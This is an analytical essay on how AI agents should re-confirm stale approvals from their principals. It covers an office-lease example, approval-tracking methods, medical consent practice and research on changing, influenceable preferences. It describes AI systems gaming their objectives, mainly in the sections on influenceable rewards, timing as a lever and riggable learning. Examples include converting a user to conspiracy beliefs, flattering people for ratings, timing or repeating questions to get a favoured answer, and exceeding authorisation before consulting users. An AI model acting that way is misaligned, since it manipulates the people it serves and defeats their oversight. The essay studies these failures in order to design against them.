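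To reduce anchoring, the agent can tell her about the new rent, ask "A or B?", and show her the January answer only after she has replied. If the answers differ, it can then ask whether she has changed her mind. This helps because two contradictory answers leave only a 53% chance that her wish has reversed, at the rates used in the section on measurement. A researcher could measure anchoring by showing a random half of principals their earlier answer before asking again, and comparing how many in each half change their choice.

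### Instructions with conditions

The agent can also ask for an instruction that allows for some changes in advance, such as "A, unless its rent rises by more than 10%". It can then watch the rent without asking her. If rent changes account for half of the switching rate, the rate of changes the agent can't see falls to 0.01 a month. With 100 points at stake and noiseless answers, her answer then lasts about two months instead of one. The agent still needs to ask again in July, but it can ask fewer questions before then.

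Such conditions are easy to word badly. If the instruction only says "unless", the agent can't tell whether to choose B, ask again or stop negotiating when the condition is met. Two rises of 6% each add up to more than 12%, so the agent also has to know whether to measure a rise from January's rent or from the latest figure. And a condition on A's rent isn't triggered if B becomes cheaper.

The limit may be wrong. Under the scoring rule from the first section, A is the better site until its rent passes £40,000, a rise of a third. With a 10% limit, the agent would sometimes ask unnecessarily, or could give her the worse office if the limit made it switch to B instead of asking. The limit is also a preference, so it can go out of date too.

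Surgeons use conditional instructions because patients can't answer under anaesthetic. For example, a patient may say in advance that the surgeon must not perform a mastectomy based on a biopsy taken during the operation. An older UK government guide, the *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment*, requires surgeons to respect that refusal if it applies to the circumstances. In *Decision making and consent*, the General Medical Council tells UK doctors that agreeing the scope of consent in advance is particularly important when treatment comes in stages, or when there would be more than one way to proceed if a known risk occurred.

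### Asking only about what a change affects

When an instruction changes, the agent has to work out which of its other permissions still hold. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind Active Preference Acquisition) offers a method for agents that book, pay for or cancel things. The method keeps a graph of what the user has permitted, facts from trusted sources, and values calculated from both. Arrows run from each item to the items that depend on it. Every item has a version number, and the graph stores each calculated value with the versions of the items it came from, so the agent can tell when the value is out of date.

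In one example, an agent is booking flights for two passengers when the user changes one passenger's travel date. The method cancels that passenger's flight, because the choice depended on the date, but keeps the other passenger's booking. The new flight costs $120 and the user's limit is $100, so the agent asks her to raise the limit for that booking and asks nothing about the other one.

Before each action, the method allows the action if every fact is current and every permission is in place, and blocks it if it breaks a business rule that the user can't waive. Otherwise, it looks up or asks for whatever is missing, leaving out anything it could recover automatically from another missing item. For example, if it lacks both the current fare and a total calculated from that fare, it looks up only the fare. Wang and colleagues prove that this gives the shortest sufficient list of items to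 look up or ask for in the current check. It doesn't guarantee the fewest questions over the whole conversation, because a new fact may reveal a consequence that the user also has to approve.

The method asks users to approve such consequences separately. For example, a user who pays a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate loses the remaining $152, and she may not have realised this when she approved the payment.

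Wang and colleagues tested the method with three language models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, while another language model played the user. Agents guided only by the company's policy took at least one unsafe action, meaning one that broke the policy or lacked proper authorisation, in 75 of 492 runs. With the graph, this fell to 8 runs, compared with 41 to 45 for three existing safeguards. In five of the six combinations of model and task type, agents with the graph also completed at least as many tasks as before.

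A second test, ClosureBench, used fixed rules instead of conversations. Wang and colleagues built 936 cases from 13 recorded actions by adding permissions and dependencies, and in most cases they changed some of these before the agent acted. The table shows how often each approach safely reached the right outcome when it could get up to 4, 8 or 16 answers, and how many cases were unsafe with up to 4 answers.

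| Approach | Unsafe cases | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse old approvals | 702 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Start again with no approvals | 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Cancel all approvals after any change | 0 | 37.5% | 58.3% | 79.2% |
| Keep unaffected approvals, ask for everything missing | 0 | 69.4% | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| Use the graph, but don't ask about consequences | 351 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
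| Authorization Closure Graph | 0 | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |

Reusing old approvals was unsafe in three quarters of cases. That doesn't show how often old approvals fail in practice, because most of the test cases deliberately included changes. Starting again was safe, but with four answers the agent never got far enough to act. The 25% of cases it got right were all ones in which it should have held back.

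In the airline conversations, by contrast, agents that cancelled all approvals after a change also acted unsafely more often, in 18 or 21 of 150 runs depending on how much they then asked for, compared with 6 for the full method. Cancelling approvals was never unsafe under fixed rules, so the difference may come from how the language models handled the extra questions. It could also be partly chance, because each task ran only once.

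The method's main gap for long-running tasks is that it has no operation for the passage of time. It responds only when the user announces a change or a new fact appears in the records. If the office principal changes her mind and says nothing, her January permission remains valid indefinitely. A designer could fix this by treating a permission as missing once it is too old for the stakes, using the threshold from the previous section. Developers must also specify every dependency by hand, and if they forget one, an old approval may stay in force when it shouldn't.

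### Events that end an approval

A designer can also decide in advance which events will end an approval. Kadaboina does this for an agent that accepts another service's terms of use on its principal's behalf. The agent must renew its acceptance if the service publishes new terms, if the agent itself changes, or if it starts acting for a different principal. Each record of acceptance includes a digital fingerprint of the agent's model, tools and settings, which is used to detect changes in the agent. The record also includes either an end date or a list of the changes that end the acceptance. A financial service might require renewal after any change, while a less sensitive one might require it only when the terms change.

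These triggers are also useful when the principal gives the approval. A new draft of the lease is like a new version of the terms, and a new head of the firm is a new principal. A change in the agent matters because a different language model may interpret the same words differently. If the firm replaces the model in April, the new model may take "near our clients" to mean a ten-minute walk, where the old one allowed a half-hour drive. The agent should check its interpretation even if the principal's wishes haven't changed.

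Kadaboina tested the rules with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach within set limits. It found no violation of nine required properties, including that the agent always renews its acceptance after a change to itself before using the service again. The search covered only a few versions of the terms and of the agent, so it doesn't prove that the rules hold over longer histories. The agent also reports its own fingerprint, which the service can't verify. New terms can stop a long task halfway through, and Kadaboina leaves open whether the agent should have a grace period to finish.

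Doctors already follow similar rules. The GMC tells them to review a patient's decision immediately before treatment, and considers this particularly important in six situations:

- A colleague had the original discussion with the patient.
- Significant time has passed.
- The patient's condition has changed.
- The doctor has reason to believe that the patient has changed her mind.
- Some aspect of the treatment has changed.
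- New information about benefits or risks might lead her to choose differently.

A doctor who takes over from a colleague is in much the same position as a new model that inherits January's answer. The list includes the passage of time, even though it needn't involve any visible event. The triggers in *Anumati* don't include it unless the designer sets an end date. The GMC also advises doctors to consider regular reviews of decisions to take no action. An agent might likewise check an old "no", since it can also go out of date.

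The *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* says that a patient's consent generally remains valid indefinitely unless she withdraws it. After a significant time, however, it is good practice for the doctor to confirm that she still wants the treatment, even if there is nothing new to tell her. An agent could likewise treat the January answer as permission to prepare the lease, but confirm with its principal before signing.

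Neither set of guidance defines "significant time" in weeks. The threshold rule shows that a single figure would suit few cases. The GMC similarly expects doctors to seek consent in a way that suits the decision's complexity, risk and possible effect on the patient.

The guide also recommends seeking consent for major procedures well in advance, then checking it before the procedure starts. If a doctor first asks just beforehand, the patient may feel too vulnerable to give valid consent. A principal who first hears the question while the landlord is waiting for a signature is under similar but milder pressure. This supports asking in both January and July, though it is professional advice and doesn't measure how often the last check reveals a change of mind.

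### What to record

"She's happy with A" is a poor record of the January conversation, because nobody could later tell what it permits. A record that the agent can check before signing might contain:

- **Action:** sign a ten-year lease on site A, with the named landlord, at £30,000 a month.
- **Consequences:** £3.6 million in rent over ten years, with no right to leave early.
- **Date and basis:** 14 January, from floor plans, before she had visited either site.
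- **Conditions:** if the rent goes above £33,000 a month, ask her again.
- **End:** the approval covers one signature. It ends on 14 February, or sooner if she withdraws it, the landlord changes the lease or someone else takes over the firm.

The end date comes from the threshold rule, under which an answer lasts about one month when 100 points are at stake and answers are noiseless. After that date, the agent can still use the old answer to guide its preparations, but it must ask her again before signing.

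Wang and colleagues designed a confirmation message that contains much of the same information. It shows the exact action, its important consequences and any conditions, and states that the approval covers one use. Only the reply "CONFIRM" counts as approval. If the user gives a reason for cancelling an order, for example, the agent records the reason but still has to ask for permission to cancel. If the action or its consequences change after she confirms, she has to approve the new version.

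An approval can be poor even if the record of it is detailed. Under the *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment*, a signed form is only evidence of consent, and the consent isn't valid if the patient lacked information or didn't agree freely. Similarly, if the principal never learned that the lease had no break clause, adding that fact to the record afterwards doesn't mean she accepted it.

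When the principal confirms an old answer, the agent should add a new entry and keep the original. In *Anumati*, each record points to the one before it and nobody deletes earlier records. Medical Protection's *When should consent be taken?* similarly advises doctors to document the confirmation in the patient's record or in a signed and dated note on the original form. The agent also needs the dates and contents of the principal's earlier replies to estimate how often she changes her mind. It should also note whether it showed her the January answer before she replied, since a "yes" after a reminder is weaker evidence that her wish has lasted.

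## Deciding which answer counts when wishes change and asking can influence them

So far the agent has followed whatever its principal wants on the day it acts, which isn't always right. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her new instruction is clear, so asking again wouldn't help. The assistant has to decide which instruction has authority.

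The assistant's own behaviour can change what Alice wants. If its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because she is more satisfied when she eats what she likes than when it keeps encouraging her to diet. She ends up content, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

### A model in which the agent can change what its principal wants

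Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of situations, s
- a set of cognitive states, θ, which cover anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions, a
- the probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that an action leads to a new situation s′ and a new cognitive state θ′
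- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state.

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. In a DR-MDP, the agent's actions can change θ, and therefore the reward function that scores later actions. The switching model used for the office lease is a special case in which the agent's actions don't affect θ.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step, even steps where the person is in a different state. The DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach.

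In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. He scores these actions as follows.

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | +100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he wants the system always to show it. No policy satisfies both preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous. The system already has every number in the table, so asking Bob more questions can't resolve the conflict.

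### Eight ways to score the agent

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose wishes score each step.

*Real-time reward* scores each step by what the person wants at that step. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. If the system always shows Bob conspiracy theories, it loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each later one. Over three steps it earns 100 points, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so it turns him into a believer. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing the person than it ever could without doing so, the change is optimal over a long enough horizon.

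To argue from these scores that Bob is better off as a believer, a defender of real-time reward has to assume that his two selves score on the same scale. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in one state gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to being influenced, while in another state she gives them 25 and 20. She prefers inaction in both states, but the system, treating her scores as comparable, keeps influencing her because she scores everything higher in the second state. Letting natural Bob increase the weight of his objection until it exceeds the later gains doesn't help, since the believer could raise his own scores in response.

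Under *final reward*, every step is scored by the wishes the person holds at the end. This is appealing because people often judge best in hindsight. But an agent that can change those final wishes has even more reason to influence the person. With Bob, a single step is enough, because he becomes a believer and gives the step 100 points, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate a response after reading it. A model can then earn a better rating by flattering people or hiding information from them.

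*Initial reward* scores everything by what the person wants at the start. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging them after he might have begun to question them. Relearning his wishes periodically might not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for the same encouragement.

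Initial reward can also push people away from their initial wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life if he tried it. An agent that counts only his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores every step at −10.

Several of the other objectives depend on a definition of influence. An agent influences a person if her wishes develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing, whether or not anyone intended the change. The table shows what each objective implies for Derek, and for Bob when he starts in his natural state and the system plans at least three steps ahead.

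| Objective | Wishes that score each step | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's wishes at that step | Yes | No |
| Final reward | His wishes at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | His wishes at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step without the agent | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | His wishes at that step, but the agent may not influence them | No | No |
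| Myopic reward | His current wishes, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state the designer considers correct | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state he could reach | No | No |

The UD in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy meets this condition if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one for which no alternative scores higher under one of these reward functions without scoring lower under another.

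Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, by recommending inaction. Constrained real-time reward also recommends inaction in the paper's three other main examples, and ParetoUD does in two of them. ParetoUD does allow some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the agent may encourage either career.

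Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general formula could choose correctly every time. They describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised, she wants the trainer to always nudge her. The rewards are identical to Bob's, but many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. An objective that uses only the rewards and the transition probabilities has to treat the two cases alike.

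### What each choice means for asking again

Carroll and colleagues don't consider when an agent should ask, so the implications here are our inference. We return to the office lease, with λ = 0.02 a month, noiseless answers and 100 points for the right site. For real-time reward, we spread the 100 points evenly over the ten years of the lease. For final reward, we award all of them according to the principal's wish at the end. We assume for now that the agent can't influence her.

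| Wish that counts | Points from signing on the January answer | Points from asking in July first | Gain before the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| In January (initial reward) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| On the day of signing | 89.3 | 100 | 10.7 |
| In each month of the lease (real-time reward) | 58.1 | 60.3 | 2.2 |
| At the end of the lease (final reward) | 50.3 | 50.4 | 0.1 |

If only the January wish counts, the agent can use a new answer to correct a misreading but not to follow a legitimate change. Suppose her January and July answers each have 10% noise, and A and B were equally likely before she first answered. If she says "B" in July, there is still a 67% chance that she wanted A in January, so the agent signs for A. It would do better to ask whether it understood her correctly in January. If she could check its notes with a 2% chance of error, asking this would raise the agent's chance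 of following her January wish by 8 percentage points.

The earlier calculations assume that her wish on the day of signing counts, so a new answer can do both jobs. This assumption resembles a variant of initial reward that Carroll and colleagues discuss in an appendix, in which the agent makes a new plan at every step and scores it by the person's current wishes. Such an agent leaves natural Bob alone and stops encouraging Derek once he dislikes poetry. But it still pushes Derek into poetry first, and if Bob is already a believer, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. The agent can learn from a new answer what Bob wants, but not whether he came to want it legitimately.

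Under real-time reward, the July question is much less valuable, because her July wish matches what she wants in only about 60% of the lease's months. Asking gains 2.2 points before any penalty for asking, so it is barely worthwhile if the penalty is 2 points and not worthwhile if it is 5. On this view, the agent should put more effort into negotiating a break clause.

Under final reward, her answer is of little use as a forecast, and asking gains the agent only 0.1 points. The agent would gain almost 50 points if it could make her fond, by the end of the lease, of whichever site it had signed for.

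The two cautious objectives have problems too. Constrained real-time reward could forbid the agent from asking, because the question may lead her to reconsider, and that counts as influence. ParetoUD can make her reply irrelevant. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the wrong site would ruin the firm and is worth −900. Whichever lease the agent signs, one of her possible selves gains 100 points and the other loses 900. No policy that might lead to a signature can satisfy both selves, not even signing for whichever site she names, so the agent never signs, however clearly she answers.

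### How timing becomes a lever

An agent may be able to steer its principal's instructions just by choosing when to ask, without persuading her of anything. Suppose a designer treats the principal's latest reply as the instruction and scores the agent on how well it carries that instruction out. The agent earns 100 points for signing for site A when told to, because A's landlord is easy to deal with, but only 60 for signing for site B when told to, because B's landlord is a hard negotiator.

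The standing instruction from January is A. If the agent doesn't ask again, it earns the full 100 points. If it asks, there is a 10.7% chance that she now says "B", and its expected score falls to 93.7 after subtracting 2 points for the question, so it has a reason not to ask. If the designer instead scored the agent by what she actually wants in July, it would expect 89.3 points without asking and 93.7 with asking, so it would ask.

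Now suppose that B is the easy site and the principal still wants A, but she misreports her wish 10% of the time. Under the rule that the latest reply counts, the agent gains 40 points as soon as she says "B", and it can keep asking in one afternoon until she does. If her errors are independent, this takes ten questions on average and loses the agent 20 points, which is less than it gains. There is a 65% chance that she says "B" at least once in the first ten replies. An agent that weighed all her replies would gain nothing this way, because nine replies of "A" and one of "B" are strong evidence for A.

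The agent can also pick a favourable moment to ask. If its principal approves 80% of proposals on Friday afternoons and 50% on Monday mornings, an agent rewarded for approval will ask on Friday afternoons. Shortening its planning horizon wouldn't prevent this, because the agent gets the approval immediately. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about clickbait, which raises engagement immediately but damages trust later, so the most short-sighted recommender has the strongest incentive to use it.

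It is sometimes legitimate for an agent to choose when to ask, such as by waiting when the principal is too rushed to think. One way to judge whether the timing is legitimate is to check whether the agent would choose the same moment if it expected the opposite answer. A designer can also test whether timing influences the answers by assigning questions to days at random and comparing the replies.

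### Conditions that rule out steering

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives formal conditions under which an agent can't steer what it learns. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first reply as final. The child earns 10 points for becoming a banker if the parent says "banker", and 1 point for becoming a doctor if the parent says "doctor". If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

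Armstrong and colleagues consider whom to ask and whether to ask at all. We extend the example to timing by replacing the two parents with one principal on two different days.

A learning process is a rule that turns a complete history h, containing everything the agent did and observed, into probabilities for each reward function R. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if the expected value of e(h),

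Σ P(h | π) e(h),

is the same for every policy π, and remains so from any point the agent might reach. The agent may learn something from asking, but it can't push the expected result in a direction it prefers.

The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. Let μ stand for the environment, which fixes how the world responds to the agent, including what the principal would say if asked. The condition requires that

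P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments. The facts about the world then determine which reward function is correct, and the agent's actions only help it find out which world it is in.

| What the principal would say | Type of process if the first reply is final |
|---|---|
| The same on Monday and Friday, though the agent doesn't know which site | Uninfluenceable |
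| A or B with equal chance on each day, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| "B" on Monday and "A" on Friday, as the agent knows | Riggable |

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and normally it gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its side loses. The agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white victory whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. It makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

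Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the converse holds on average if the set of possible environments is large enough. Riggable processes can lead an agent to give up reward with certainty. Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 point whatever the child's career. The child still asks her, for a total of 9 points instead of 1, even though the penalty makes that choice worse for both a banker and a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process would produce this kind of waste under some relabelling of its reward functions.

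Simulated agents on a four-by-three grid illustrate the problem. The agent asks a parent by walking to the parent's square. When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walked to the mother even though it could already predict her reply. It earned 9.5 points, while an agent that treated her predictable reply as settled went straight to the money and earned 9.9. When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money. By its own scoring it earned 4.9 points, because without a reply it counted both careers as equally likely to be right. By the reward function that both parents would have named, it earned −0.1 when it could have earned 0.9. These toy problems show that the failures are possible but don't indicate how often real agents avoid or repeat questions.

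Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. It gains nothing from doing so if its goal is the reward that someone *would have written* if nobody had switched the agent on. More generally, the designer fixes a default policy and defines the correct reward function as the one the learning process would have produced under that policy.

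For the lease, the designer could define the goal as the site the principal would have named if the agent had done nothing to affect her view and then asked her a plain question at noon on 1 July. The agent could still ask on a Friday, but her reply would matter only as evidence of what she would have said under the default policy. Scheduling the question for noon wouldn't be enough, because the agent could influence her answer by praising site A throughout June.

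The earlier calculations take her actual wish on the day of signing as the goal and her replies as evidence about it. They are uninfluenceable under a narrower assumption, that the agent can't change her wish and doesn't choose the day. If it can bring the signing forward to a week when she happens to favour the easier site, it can influence the goal.

These conditions are restrictive. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will "almost certainly be riggable". A principal who wants to be able to revise the agent's rules along the way therefore can't also expect a guarantee against rigging. The designer also has to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as the person to ask.

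The counterfactual method can also exclude good influence. Suppose the agent finds that site A floods and tells the principal, who then prefers B. If the agent hadn't told her, she would have named A. The designer could include disclosing such facts in the default policy, but would have to anticipate which facts matter. Natural shifts reward has the same weakness, because it gives no credit for improvements in a person's wishes that the agent made possible.

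### Earlier wishes against later ones

The case for following an old instruction is strongest when the principal meant it to bind her later self. Alice asked her assistant to refuse exactly the request she later made. If the assistant gives in at once, her first instruction will have achieved nothing. Economists have long studied such arrangements. Carroll and colleagues cite Strotz's 1955 work on people who expect to depart from their own plans and either commit themselves in advance or choose only plans they will keep. They also cite Schelling's work on the rules people set for themselves and the outsiders they rely on to enforce them.

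An AI agent could enforce a person's plan unusually reliably, because it can commit to carrying it out if the person can't switch it off. That reliability also makes lock-in dangerous. Carroll and colleagues note that studies of self-control usually concern cases where the better course is clear, such as giving up smoking. A choice between two offices is different, since nothing shows that the July preference is a lapse.

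The first argument for following the present self is autonomy. The person giving the instruction today is the one whose life or firm it affects, and she may have learned something since the earlier instruction. As Carroll and colleagues report, Parfit argued that any judgement of a life must be made from some particular moment. January is therefore no more neutral a standpoint than July. Parfit's "present aim theory" holds that a person should act on her present aims without giving special weight to her future ones. If she applies the theory afresh at each decision, then under it she should choose A in January and B in July.

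However, this argument is weaker if someone has manipulated her present aims. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could pass that test, and proposes requiring her approval both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends this idea to long sequences of actions. Pettigrew also suggests averaging the utilities of a person's different selves, but this requires a weight for each self. Carroll and colleagues point out that if she reassesses the weights at every decision, her plans may be inconsistent.

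They conclude that there may be no definitive optimum when preferences change. A designer has to choose between adding value cautiously, which tends to favour inaction, and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain "cautiously optimistic" because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do so, and AI assistants might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs. This hope is reasonable, but it gives a designer no test for which trade-offs are acceptable. An agent that serves many people may also have more opportunities and stronger incentives to influence them than a friend does.

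*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adopts the DR-MDP but argues that caution can't replace a judgement about which changes are good. It takes the ParetoUD result as evidence that robustness alone "collapses alignment into triviality". This criticism is fair in cases like Bob's, where the only acceptable policy is to do nothing, but too strong as a general claim, because ParetoUD still recommends helping Taylor out of indecision. *Constructive Alignment* also argues that existing alignment methods each favour different moments in a person's history, so designers build in a choice of moment even if they never consider the question.

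For the office lease, we can defend following the July wish on narrower grounds. When the principal said in January that she preferred A, she didn't ask the agent to hold her to it. She remains free to decide until the firm signs, and she probably knows more by July. In January, she would have had no obvious reason to object to changing her mind later based on better information. The defence would fail if she had asked to be held to A, or if the agent had caused the change by means she would have rejected.

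If she did ask to be bound, the agent needs a way to tell a lapse from a considered change, and one option is a waiting period agreed in advance. Suppose she says in January, "Don't let me switch to B just because I've fallen for its roof terrace," and in July she asks for B. Assume there is an even chance that this is the temptation she foresaw. Assume also that such temptations last two days on average, end at a constant rate and don't return, while considered changes last. If the agent waits a week and she repeats the request, the chance that she is still acting on the temptation falls to about 3%. She keeps most of the protection she asked for and can still change her mind. The agent should ask only once, on the agreed day, because if it could choose the day or keep asking, it could get the answer that suited it.

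If the agent may have caused the change, waiting doesn't help, because a wish the agent shaped may last as long as any other. The agent's record of the principal's replies is also weak evidence if the agent chose when to ask. The firm could instead have a colleague with no stake in the result read what the agent told the principal about each site and then ask her the question.

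## Testing whether an agent notices that an answer is out of date

An agent may still sign the lease in July without asking, even if its instructions include the threshold rule. To follow the rule, it has to notice that the answer is old, that a mistake would do a lot of harm, or that something relevant has happened since January. Testers can check whether it notices each of these in simulated episodes, where they control whether the principal has changed her mind.

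### Pairs of episodes

Suppose the principal says "A" in January, the agent spends months on other work, and in July it has to sign. The testers make two copies of this episode that are identical except that the principal still wants A in one and now wants B in the other. In both copies, she answers truthfully if the agent asks.

If the text contains no hint of a change, the agent can't tell the copy where the answer has changed from the copy where it hasn't until it asks. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) uses this design to test whether agents check old notes, with an identical first prompt in both copies. An agent should ask equally often in both, so a clear difference means the testers accidentally left a clue in the text. These pairs can show whether an agent asks more often when the answer is older or the stakes are higher, but not whether it detects changes.

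A second comparison tests whether the agent uses clues that an answer is out of date. The testers add either an email saying that the main client has moved or an equally long email about the office printer. An agent that asks its principal again only after the first email has understood which news matters, and is not just reacting to news in general.

The table gives the best action in four such episodes, assuming that answers are noiseless, λ = 0.02 a month, each question loses 2 points, and the client's move raises the chance of a changed wish to 40%.

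| Age of answer | Loss from a mistake | Clue | Chance her wish has changed | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 100 | None | 0.5% | Sign |
| 6 months | 100 | None | 10.7% | Ask |
| 6 months | 10 | None | 10.7% | Sign |
| 6 months | 10 | Client has moved | 40% | Ask |

A test with only one level of stakes would miss the difference between the second and third rows. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address a user supplied sixty days ago. An agent can use it unchecked for printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable. When only the size of the loss changed, the paper's method, AMV-Guard, checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. Methods that ignored the loss checked equally often at all three levels.

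Varying only the age of the answer may also achieve nothing. *ChurnBench* (2026), a test of agents that use changing company data, reports that the age of the stored data had no effect on errors because the system refreshed it on a schedule. Errors depended instead on the time between refreshes multiplied by the rate of change. In the switching model, too, the chance of a reversal depends only on λ multiplied by the age. Testers should therefore include some principals who often change their minds and some who rarely do, and give the agent enough history to tell them apart.

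The testers then count missed questions, which the agent should have asked because the wish had changed, separately from needless questions, which it asked when the wish had not changed. A question counts only if it comes before the signature. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) examined 313 runs in which an agent exceeded its authority and also consulted the user. In 68.4% of them, every question came after the first unauthorised action. Some episodes should have the principal change her mind after the agent has decided to sign but before it signs. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) covers this case by judging a decision at the moment an agent carries it out.

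Testers also need to count refusals, since an agent that never signs anything makes neither error. A question that turns out to be unnecessary isn't always a mistake. In the second row of the table, asking is right even though the principal will confirm A about nine times in ten. Wang and colleagues therefore compare AMV-Guard with an ideal planner that has the same information, rather than with one that knows in advance which facts have changed.

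### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose three agents each face 1,000 commitments. The principal's answers about them are six months old, and the principal's wishes have since changed in 107 cases. The first agent never asks again, and the second always does. The third uses clues and asks in 80% of the changed cases and 10% of the unchanged ones. A decision is accurate if the agent asks when the wish has changed or doesn't ask when it hasn't.

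| Agent | Accuracy | Missed | Needless | Loss at 100 per error | Loss at 10 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 89.3% | 107 | 0 | 10,700 | 1,070 |
| Asks selectively | 88.9% | 21 | 89 | 2,490 | 564 |
| Always asks | 10.7% | 0 | 893 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

When an error loses 100 points, accuracy ranks the three agents in exactly the wrong order. It gives a missed question and a needless one equal weight, but a missed question loses 98 points more than asking would have, as much as 49 needless questions at 2 points each.

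The selective agent scores lower than the one that always asks because it signs without asking in about 825 cases, and in 2.6% of those the principal's wish has changed. Signing without asking therefore loses 2.6 points on average, while asking loses 2. To score higher than the agent that always asks, the selective agent would have to ask in at least 85% of the cases where the wish has changed, with the same rate of needless questions.

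If an error loses only 10 points, the selective agent loses an average of 0.26 points on each case it lets through, and it is easily the best of the three. It is the best whenever an error loses between about 4 and 77 points. An agent should never ask below that range and always ask above it.

In *CAPTURE*, Hossain and colleagues prove a version of the threshold rule for an agent that has to tell a real change of preference from a false memory that an attacker has planted. They add that the theorem does not establish how accurate real answers are.

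The results also need reweighting, because half the episodes in a paired test contain a changed wish, compared with 107 in 1,000 here. Without reweighting, the selective agent would appear to lose 1,900 points per 1,000 episodes at 10 points per error, barely better than the 2,000 for always asking. With the correct weights, its loss is less than a third as large.

A small test may not show which agent is better. If an agent asks in 80 of 100 changed episodes, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 71 to 87%, which includes the 85% it needs to do better than always asking. If it asks in 320 of 400, the interval is 76 to 84%, so the testers can conclude that the agent falls short of 85%.

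### HorizonBench: finding an old preference and updating it

*HorizonBench* tests whether an agent sees what a clue implies, which it must do before it can react to the clue. The benchmark contains six months of generated conversations between an assistant and each of 360 simulated users, with a record of every change in each user's preferences.

For each user, the generator keeps a graph that links related preferences, such as diet, choice of restaurant and social plans. It then creates life events, each with a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. For each event that changes them, a language model writes the event and clearly different values for two to five linked preferences. A short conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences, although later conversations may reveal them.

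The researchers based these settings on a study of 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9%) of the 470 events that took place, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This is evidence that events can change wishes quickly, but it doesn't give a value for λ, because participants chose preferences they expected the event to affect and some of the movement may be response noise.

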